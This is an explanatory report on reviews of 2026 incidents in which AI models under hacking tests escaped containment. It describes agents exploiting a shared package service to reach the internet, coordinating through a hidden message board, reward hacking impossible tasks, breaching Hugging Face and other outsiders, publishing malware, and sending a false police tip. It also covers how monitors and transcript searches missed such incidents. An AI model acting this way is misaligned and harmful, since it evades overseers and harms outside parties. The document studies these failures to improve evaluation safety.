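# Post-incident review and joint investigation with third-party evaluators in AI safety evaluation

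## What a review after an evaluation incident is, and the 2026 cases

A post-incident review in AI safety evaluation examines how a model under test came to affect people or computer systems outside the test. The model's developer may carry it out alone or with the firm that built the test, and may also let outside researchers study the records and write their own report. Companies have long written up outages and break-ins in much the same way. The practice became more important for AI developers in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models taking hacking tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

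These reviews are harder than the write-up of an ordinary outage because the model chose its own steps, in some cases for more than a day of continuous work. The review has to account for those steps as well as the human mistakes that came before them, such as leaving a network connection open or misjudging an alert.

### Why a safety test can harm outsiders

Developers test for dangerous capabilities before release to decide which safeguards the product needs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the example of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities in software. A developer that skipped such a test would not learn what its model could do until customers were using it.

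Released products carry classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. If a classifier stops an attack during a capability test, the tester learns that the classifier works but not what the model could do if someone got round it. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximum capability. Anthropic does the same in its cybersecurity tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), although the models in those incidents had kept their safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, went further and also gave models open access to the internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, according to its *Incident Report*.

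With the classifiers off, testers rely almost entirely on containment, usually by running the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Anthropic concedes that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment holds. At OpenAI, agents (models that work by themselves over many steps, using software tools) broke out through a previously unknown vulnerability. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left a connection to the internet open. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they used it to approach real people. All three organisations had told a model to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally block such requests, but none had asked it to attack an outsider.

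Both developers later estimated how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by more than 99 percent when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Both companies were testing products they sell, after the fact, but their results are still good evidence that the danger came largely from how the tests were set up, which is why the reviews spend so much effort on the setup.

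### Flags, runs and transcripts

The tests in both main cases were capture-the-flag tasks, a format also used in human hacking competitions. The tester places a piece of data, the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The data itself is arbitrary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the flag serves as proof that the model got past whatever protected it. Anthropic began its cybersecurity testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks.

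Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or does not, and the tester can leave the method open. But leaving the method open can also leave the boundaries of the exercise unclear. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, none of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise or limited where the model could look for the flag.

An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one task, from start to finish. Each run produces a transcript, the record of what the model wrote, what it did and what came back. The transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Reviewers rely heavily on the chain of thought because it is the closest thing they have to a statement of the model's reasons. But it is not reliable, and Anthropic cautions that language models do not always put into words everything that affects what they do.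 The length of the runs also makes review difficult. Those in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

The evaluation pipeline is everything that produces a test result: the task and its prompt, the test environment, the network settings, the logging, the scoring and any later review. The Anthropic incidents show why a reviewer has to look at all of it. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the network settings allowed it. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the runs. Correcting only the network setting would have left the next such error just as hard to notice.

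### Who takes part

The developer trains the model and usually decides which tests it must take, but often does not build them. An evaluation partner is an outside firm that builds or runs test environments for the developer. In the Anthropic incidents, this was the security company Irregular. A third-party evaluator, such as METR or AISI, assesses a developer's models or practices and reaches its own conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that such evaluators should know how to assess frontier models, including how an evaluation can mislead, and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

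An affected party is a person or organisation outside the test whose systems or data the model touched. The best known is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. Authorities are public bodies, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that can receive incident reports, give advice or act on what they learn.

These roles are best assigned incident by incident, because the same organisation can hold more than one of them. AISI evaluates other organisations' models, but in July 2026 the incident arose in a test that AISI was running, and it had to investigate itself. By October, three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers, Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about working together on evaluation.

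### Internal, joint and independent reviews

Reviews differ in who chooses the questions, who holds the data and who controls publication. In an internal review, the developer does all three. OpenAI's technical report came from an internal review, although OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, partly to assist its lawyers, and its findings reached the public through OpenAI's report.

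An internal review can examine material that outsiders can't easily access. OpenAI went back through the training of the models involved and looked for earlier signs of the same behaviour. But readers can't tell what the developer left out. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. That suspicion seems far-fetched in the case of Hugging Face, which had reported a break-in before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. Still, a developer can do little to dispel such suspicion by publishing more of its own findings.

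A joint review includes the evaluation partner. Anthropic carried out its July review in collaboration with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Working together made sense because each firm controlled part of the pipeline. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built gave it access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither could have reconstructed it alone. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes Irregular as saying that such risks call for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". A joint review pools knowledge, but both participants have a reputation to protect, and in this case the account the public read was Anthropic's.

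In an independent investigation, outsiders write the report, but they may still depend heavily on the developer. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and supplied the transcripts. It also had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove any non-public information from the report before publication. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI had agreed from the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Independence here meant that the investigators drew their own conclusions and told readers about the limits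 on their work, not that they could investigate whatever they liked.

Terms differ between agreements. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic planned in October to let some evaluators publish without its approval but require others to get it. Experts objected that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

Press reports use these words more loosely. Kumari's article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* refers to a "joint review" by AISI and Anthropic but describes a separate analysis from each. A reader who took the phrase literally would assume the two had agreed on a common set of findings.

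### The blameless postmortem

Anthropic says it approached the repairs in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". In software operations, a postmortem is a written account of a failure that covers the timeline, causes and repairs. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, and ask what in the system allowed an ordinary mistake to do so much damage. Aviation and medicine have similar traditions because investigators rely on pilots and clinicians to report their own errors.

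The main purpose of blamelessness is to encourage candour. An engineer who expects punishment for a wrong network setting will volunteer as little as possible, and the next team will make the same mistake. Blamelessness also changes what the review recommends. If a review concludes that one person forgot to close a connection, the obvious remedy is to tell that person to be more careful, which does nothing to stop someone else from forgetting. A review that instead finds that nobody was responsible for checking the connection before a test can recommend assigning that check to someone.

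In its version of blameless review, Anthropic treated the fixes as though it alone were responsible. It can therefore repair its own side without waiting for Irregular or arguing with it about fault, but outsiders learn less about which firm did what. A blameless review also does not settle liability, and an affected party with a claim for damages would want a more exact word than the generous "misunderstanding".

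Reviewers can usefully start by assuming that an engineer acted reasonably on the available information, but with a model, one of the main things they have to find out is whether it did. In July, Anthropic said its models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. By September, it had instead found that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

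### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. Many of their tasks had no valid solution, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of these were about ways to get a passing score without solving the task. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

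Agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied users' private data and placed some of it in public repositories.

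Other outsiders besides Hugging Face were involved. The agents stored stolen credentials and attack tools in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal. Modal has said that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, running without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind.

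### Anthropic's four incidents

The Anthropic cases were smaller, and nobody at the company knew about them for months. Anthropic found three in July 2026, when the OpenAI disclosure prompted it to search its old transcripts, and a fourth in August. The four cases involved seven runs and four models. In every run, a single instance of Claude worked in an environment from the same evaluation partner, and the prompt stated that it had no internet access. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, and the others between April and 23 July, when the search began.

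In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact. The fictional target of its task shared a name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company in four separate runs. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

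Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The Opus 4.7 incident did the most damage, but Anthropic is most worried by this one because Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish the package despite clear signs that it was on the real internet.

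An internal research model, which Anthropic rates as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in ability, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first saw this as encouraging. But when it restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack more often than not, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

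In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth and, on a preliminary assessment, does not consider it more severe than the other three.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure by the time it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have known about it if Anthropic had not contacted them. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered its intruder itself.

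Other organisations reported incidents in the same year, and the table lists them after the two main cases.

| Date (2026) | Organisation | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January; April to July | Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model | Seven runs reached real systems through a connection that should have been closed |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI | An internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
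| 25–28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs; AISI found no resulting real-world harm |
| Reported by October | Meta | Muse Spark | Kumari names it as a similar incident that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls |

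## Searching past evaluation runs for missed incidents

Before July 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sample will show a fault that occurs in one run out of ten but will probably miss one that occurs in a handful of runs out of many thousands.

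To find such rare cases, a developer has to search its old transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. It is hard to know when the search is complete, because nobody has a list of the missed incidents to check the results against. A search that overlooks half of them can lead to the same announcement as one that finds them all.

### The July search

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July to find out whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. On the first day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have been online and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents it made public on 30 July.

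Anthropic limited its search to cybersecurity runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, 141,006 in total. Claude did not go online in all of these runs, and the search left out other evaluations that Anthropic had run. In each incident Anthropic reported, the model had both reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The search found three such incidents across six runs, four of which were against the same company. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500 (author's arithmetic).

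No group of people could have read all the material in the time available. One person spending a minute on each transcript, without stopping, would have needed about 98 days (author's arithmetic), and some transcripts record more than a day of work by the model. Anthropic instead used an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records and decides as it goes what to query and open. This is fast because the agent can follow promising leads, but coverage depends on the agent's choices. If it never looks for a batch of files, nobody would notice from the results that they were missed.

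In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first complaint is fair. Two days is a quick response, but it is more damaging that Anthropic began its search only because of another company's accident.

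### The batch that the search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. These transcripts came from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic scanned them and found the fourth incident, which had occurred about seven months earlier, in January.

Anthropic says it relied on the agentic search because there was a great deal of material and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. By its account, the agent missed the whole set of runs that included the January transcript, rather than reading that transcript and misjudging it. Even a perfect reading of the 141,006 eligible runs would therefore not have turned up the fourth incident.

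The search was limited to runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, but the incidents had happened because the company was wrong about which environments were closed. A search that starts from the company's own description of its test environments will repeat the mistakes in that description. It would be safer to start from a full inventory of transcripts and treat every environment as open until someone has checked it.

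Anthropic found the gap while preparing records for METR, so it benefited from the investigation before the investigation began. Preparing records for an outsider means asking whether the set is complete, which is easy to forget when the aim is to find break-ins fast.

### The wider search

Anthropic then stopped trying to guess which runs had been exposed and gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, the in-house group that probes models for dangerous capabilities, and transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic also added transcripts from reinforcement learning environments, where models train by attempting tasks for reward, and the logs of subagents, the helper instances a model starts to handle part of a task.

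Having a capable model read all of that would have been very expensive, so Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Machines inside a closed network normally use private IP addresses, which work only within that network, so a public address in a transcript suggests that the model contacted something outside, or tried to. It doesn't prove it, because a model can write down a web address from memory and a test environment can contain realistic fake ones. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 percent of the total.

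Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million and picked out the same four incidents. Anthropic reports that it found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the scan began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the scan as what it took to find them. The scan allowed Anthropic to state that there was nothing else as bad, and the value of that statement depends on how much the scan would have caught.

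In August, Anthropic also ran a separate check on its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, using automated monitors to look for sandbox escapes and misconfigured sandboxes. Among evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken out to reach unauthorized outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This check covered less than the wider search, but looking for misconfigurations as well as escapes is useful because misconfigurations are more common and a developer can fix them before a model does any damage through them.

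### How much four out of four proves

The usual measure of a search like this is recall, the share of the real incidents in a collection that the search finds. Anthropic's wider search could lose an incident in two places. The filter might fail to flag the transcript, or Claude might read the transcript and see nothing wrong. Overall recall is therefore the product of two numbers:

overall recall = (share of incidents that the filter flags) × (share of flagged incidents that Claude recognises)

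If each share were 90 percent, the search would find 81 percent of incidents, and if each were 70 percent, it would find 49 percent. (These figures, and the others in this part and the next, are the author's arithmetic.) Using a better model for the review would not find incidents the filter missed, because the filter excluded roughly 472 million transcripts from Claude's review.

The visible evidence about the search's recall, the share of incidents it catches, is that it found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Four cases are too few to show that recall is high. If the search has the same chance R of catching each incident, independently of the others, its chance of catching all four is R⁴. This equals 0.05 when R is about 0.47, so a search that missed slightly more than half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. At the one-sided 95 percent confidence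 level, the result is compatible with any recall from about 47 percent upwards.

Even that calculation overstates how well the search works, because it treats the four incidents as an independent test. Anthropic already knew about them, so if an early version of the filter had missed one, someone would presumably have noticed and changed the filter. The four were also similar. They all came from the same partner's tests, and their long runs gave the model many chances to leave a public address in the transcript. Finding them is hardly any evidence that the search would catch a break-in during a short coding task, through a script that printed no addresses, which could be much harder to spot.

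The review by Claude may also have missed incidents. Anthropic tested one of its existing offline monitors on the Mythos 5 incident and found that the monitor would probably have missed it, because the model had insisted in writing that everything was simulated, which made the activity look permitted. The wider search did find that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it. Human reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings. In separate work on training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long.

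### How to test a search

A developer could measure recall directly by planting test cases. People who had no part in designing the search would write or simulate transcripts of break-ins, hide them among the real ones and count how many the search found. If it found all 59 of 59 planted incidents, the lower limit on recall would rise from 47 percent to about 95 percent. Making 59 transcripts would cost very little compared with having Claude review 9.2 million.

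The result would hold only for incidents resembling the planted ones, so the planted cases should differ from one another. Planting 59 copies of the PyPI incident, for example, would mostly test whether the search can find that incident. Some cases should be short, some should come from tests unrelated to hacking, some should show the model insisting that its surroundings are simulated, and some should contain no address in plain text.

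People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the filter set aside. This is worth doing, but a sample of practical size can't rule out a large number of missed incidents. If readers find no incident in 3,000 transcripts, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains one. Among 472 million transcripts, there could still be up to about 470,000 incidents. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read about 140 million transcripts and find no incident.

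Human readers are more useful for finding faults that affect many runs. A wrong network setting will often be present in every run of a test, whether or not the model does any harm with it. Reading a few transcripts from each test environment is therefore a much better use of people's time than sampling at random from the whole collection. Readers could also check a sample of the flagged transcripts that Claude cleared.

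*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an earlier case study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The researchers looked for problems with test quality, such as models refusing a task or tools not working, and for the typical ways in which models fail. They encouraged other evaluators to review their transcripts in the same way. Anthropic's collection was about 75,000 times larger, so a developer of that size can use this sort of reading only to supplement an automated search.

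Logs kept by network equipment offer a further check because they can record connections missing from the transcript, which shows a connection only if the model mentions it or a tool prints it. Comparing logs and transcripts from the same runs would show how often the filter misses a real connection. Anthropic has acknowledged that both it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed their network logs or transcripts more thoroughly.

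### Searches by evaluators and other developers

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July, it encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews. Third-party evaluators had as much reason to do so, since they run the same kinds of tests. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and "currently [had] no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". It promised a more detailed update soon, but does not appear to have published one by early October.

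METR made the statement in a short note at the top of a post on another topic. It did not say how many runs it had scanned or what it had looked for, so outsiders cannot estimate the scan's recall even roughly. The wording is suitably cautious for an initial scan, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that METR's evaluations had caused no harm.

The post itself was about outsiders attacking METR, but it illustrates two problems that also affect anyone searching old evaluations. The first is that suspicious activity is easily lost among the odd behaviour that testing normally produces. In March, an attacker stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff were slow to notice because their evaluations normally use models very heavily and produce many odd errors, most of them meaningless. The second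 problem is that records are not always where the organisation thinks it put them. In May, METR learned that a database meant to hold only non-sensitive data also contained some data from sensitive models. No test agent escaped in either case, and METR believes that the attackers saw no sensitive data. METR has since extended its logging and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

Irregular, the evaluation partner in the Anthropic incidents, also searched for missed incidents. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a few interactions in which its environments had unintended internet access and models took offensive actions in the real world. An evaluation partner is well placed to make such a search because it works with more than one developer. It can check every model that ran in a faulty environment it built, while Anthropic can check what Claude did there.

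A developer may also have no record of an incident because the evaluator ran the test and kept the transcripts. OpenAI learned of the July incident at AISI when AISI told it on 3 August. OpenAI has since said it will review its approach to third-party testing, including how evaluators should notify it when something goes wrong. Until such arrangements exist, a developer that searches only its own files may miss some of the riskiest tests of its models.

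Outsiders sometimes find evidence without access to internal files. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI. The Next Web reports that researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. Tracing an attack to a particular developer from outside is difficult, so both claims need more support than these brief accounts provide. Still, cases that outsiders find on their own are the best available test of a developer's search, because the developer could not have tuned the search to find them.

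### What "no further incidents found" can mean

In September, Anthropic said that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, describes a series of other cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, submitted forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe, so they do not contradict the September statement, which did not rule out lesser incidents.

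Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the October cases came out of the same transcript review that had begun in July. According to the Japanese trade article ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic at first concentrated on cybersecurity evaluations with the internet switched off. It later widened the review to include tests that use live websites, internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

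Missed incidents are harder to find in tests that use live websites than in tests that should be sealed from the internet. If a test should be sealed, any contact with the internet is a fault, so reviewers can reasonably filter transcripts for public addresses. When a test uses live websites, nearly every transcript will contain public addresses. The reviewer then has to judge whether each thing the model did on those sites was acceptable, which is difficult because a form that Claude should not have submitted can look much like one that it should have.

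One of these cases shows that a minor incident can stay hidden for weeks. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to the police account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, ten weeks later and almost three weeks after the company published the results of its wider search. Either the transcript was among the 481 million and the search missed it or ranked it too low to report, or the collection was incomplete.

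The police department called the delay unacceptable and objected to any suggestion that the matter was trivial. Anthropic had ranked the cases by what they revealed about alignment and security, and by that measure, a false tip that landed in a spam folder is far less serious than a break-in. A police force has good reason to rank invented evidence about a killing higher than Anthropic did. A search for "severe" incidents returns only what the searcher considers severe, so a developer should publish its severity threshold along with the result.

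Anthropic's two searches make it unlikely that its collection still holds another long cybersecurity run in which Claude conspicuously broke into a company. They are much weaker evidence about quieter incidents, tests where internet access was intended, and transcripts that other organisations hold. Anthropic seems to accept this, since its October report refers only to the cases it has "identified to date".

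Other developers may have less reason to search so thoroughly. The Next Web points out that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that Anthropic's experience shows how burdensome knowing can be. A developer that never searches its old transcripts avoids that burden and has nothing to report. Its record will look cleaner than Anthropic's, and unless an affected party or an outside researcher notices something, nobody will be able to tell whether it had no incidents or never found them.

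## Finding and fixing what failed in the developer's own evaluation pipeline

Once a developer knows that a model got out of a test, it has to work backwards from the harm to find each point where a person or a control could have stopped the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such reviews in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff noticed trouble several times but let the tests continue, while Anthropic's staff missed the problem because nobody was watching the runs.

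### How OpenAI reconstructed the incident

Other AI companies began asking OpenAI for details within days. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), one question was how the model had rationalized its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, five weeks after disclosing the incident.

OpenAI set out to reconstruct what the agents had done, understand why the safeguards had failed and prevent a recurrence. The reconstruction is the most solid part and includes a table of events timed to the minute, from 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to an internal software service, to 20 July, when staff deleted an administrator account that an agent had created the day before.

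Some of the reconstruction also rests on records that OpenAI did not control. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Working from separate logs, it had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found, so both companies had identified the same attacker.

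In July, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike and other advisers were validating its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on other third parties. A security company is well placed to answer these questions about a computer intrusion, but they do not cover why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it corrected any, so CrowdStrike's involvement adds only modest support for OpenAI's account.

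To study the models' behaviour, OpenAI ran automated reviews of the agents' chains of thought, actions and final outputs across millions of past runs. It was right to include training runs as well as tests, because the behaviour had started in training.

### Warning signs from May to July

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy so that test machines could install tools without going online. Artifactory itself had internet access because it had to fetch packages from outside.

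On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database and wrote a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

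By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from one another's notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and correctly concluded that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. This was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

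The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses fixed. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered. Eight days later, they had evidently still not heard what the on-call staff learned on 27 June. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem and fixed the weaknesses they could see. But the research model had been in training while the message board and the internet connection were open, and its agents soon found a new way to leave notes.

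According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Failing to act was the bigger problem. In late May and on 27 June, people had already seen what was happening, so better detection would have added little.

OpenAI judged these signs differently in two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says they "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" is the better word, because with it OpenAI admits that the decision to carry on was wrong given what people knew at the time.

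The response was slow even on 19 July, when an alert finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents got into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Why OpenAI says both alignment and security failed

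In the companion post, OpenAI names three contributing problems: the models were misaligned, its product safeguards did not cover internal tests, and staff did not properly escalate early warnings.

OpenAI's evidence for misalignment comes largely from training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings, especially when their tools did not work, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that offered no way to set one, so it took control of the underlying system and changed the time. Researchers call earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not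 intend "reward hacking".

The evaluation gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier is hard to accept given its own timeline. The company attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But agents had met impossible tasks in at least two training runs in May, and OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent. The company also admits that at the scale of its training it is difficult to make sure that every task can be solved as intended. Only the messages were unusual, and they resulted from the other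 two.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

That claim needs some caution because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident again is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. A day's warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff had two weeks' warning and let the test continue.

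### The layers that failed at Anthropic

Anthropic had a simpler sequence of events to reconstruct. It lists several measures, each for a different stage of a test, that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The first chance to catch the problem came when the task was being written. A second person comparing the prompt with the test environment could have noticed that the prompt told the model it had no internet access but set no limits, and asked what the model should do if it found a real system. Anthropic thinks it likely that Claude would not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the exercise. That was still a guess in July, but such a check takes almost no effort.

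Anthropic has since recommended writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds online is part of the simulation.

A web search for the fictional target's name before the test would probably also have found the real company that Opus 4.7 later attacked.

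The next opportunity to catch the mistake came after the environment was ready but before a model ran in it, when someone could have checked every route to the internet. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the test machine had a direct connection, so trying to open one outside website from it would have exposed the mistake. That test would not have been enough for OpenAI's agents, because their machines had no direct connection. A tester would also have had to check what Artifactory and other shared services could reach.

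Testers should also have confirmed that the intended target was working. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model looked elsewhere after it could not reach its target. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but it is easier to fix because testers can simply check that a machine is switched on. With a very hard hacking task, they may not know whether a solution exists until someone finds one.

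People or software watching the logs during a run could have intervened. Mythos 5 tried to find a phone number, tried to get money to pay for one and opened an email account before it could publish its malicious package. Each step was a sign that the model was dealing with the outside world. An alert after the package went online would have been of limited use, because real systems ran it within the hour. A monitor has to be able to stop the model as well as notify someone.

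Reviewing transcripts or network logs after a run is the last opportunity to find a failure. The review can protect the next target, though it cannot undo the damage from that run. If someone had read the January transcript in January, Anthropic might have closed the open connection before the April incident.

These layers all depended on the belief that the network was closed, so they were not really separate. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was closed, and people had little reason to watch for internet traffic in a test they thought was offline. When the belief turned out to be false, every layer failed. Anthropic conceded in August that it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration.

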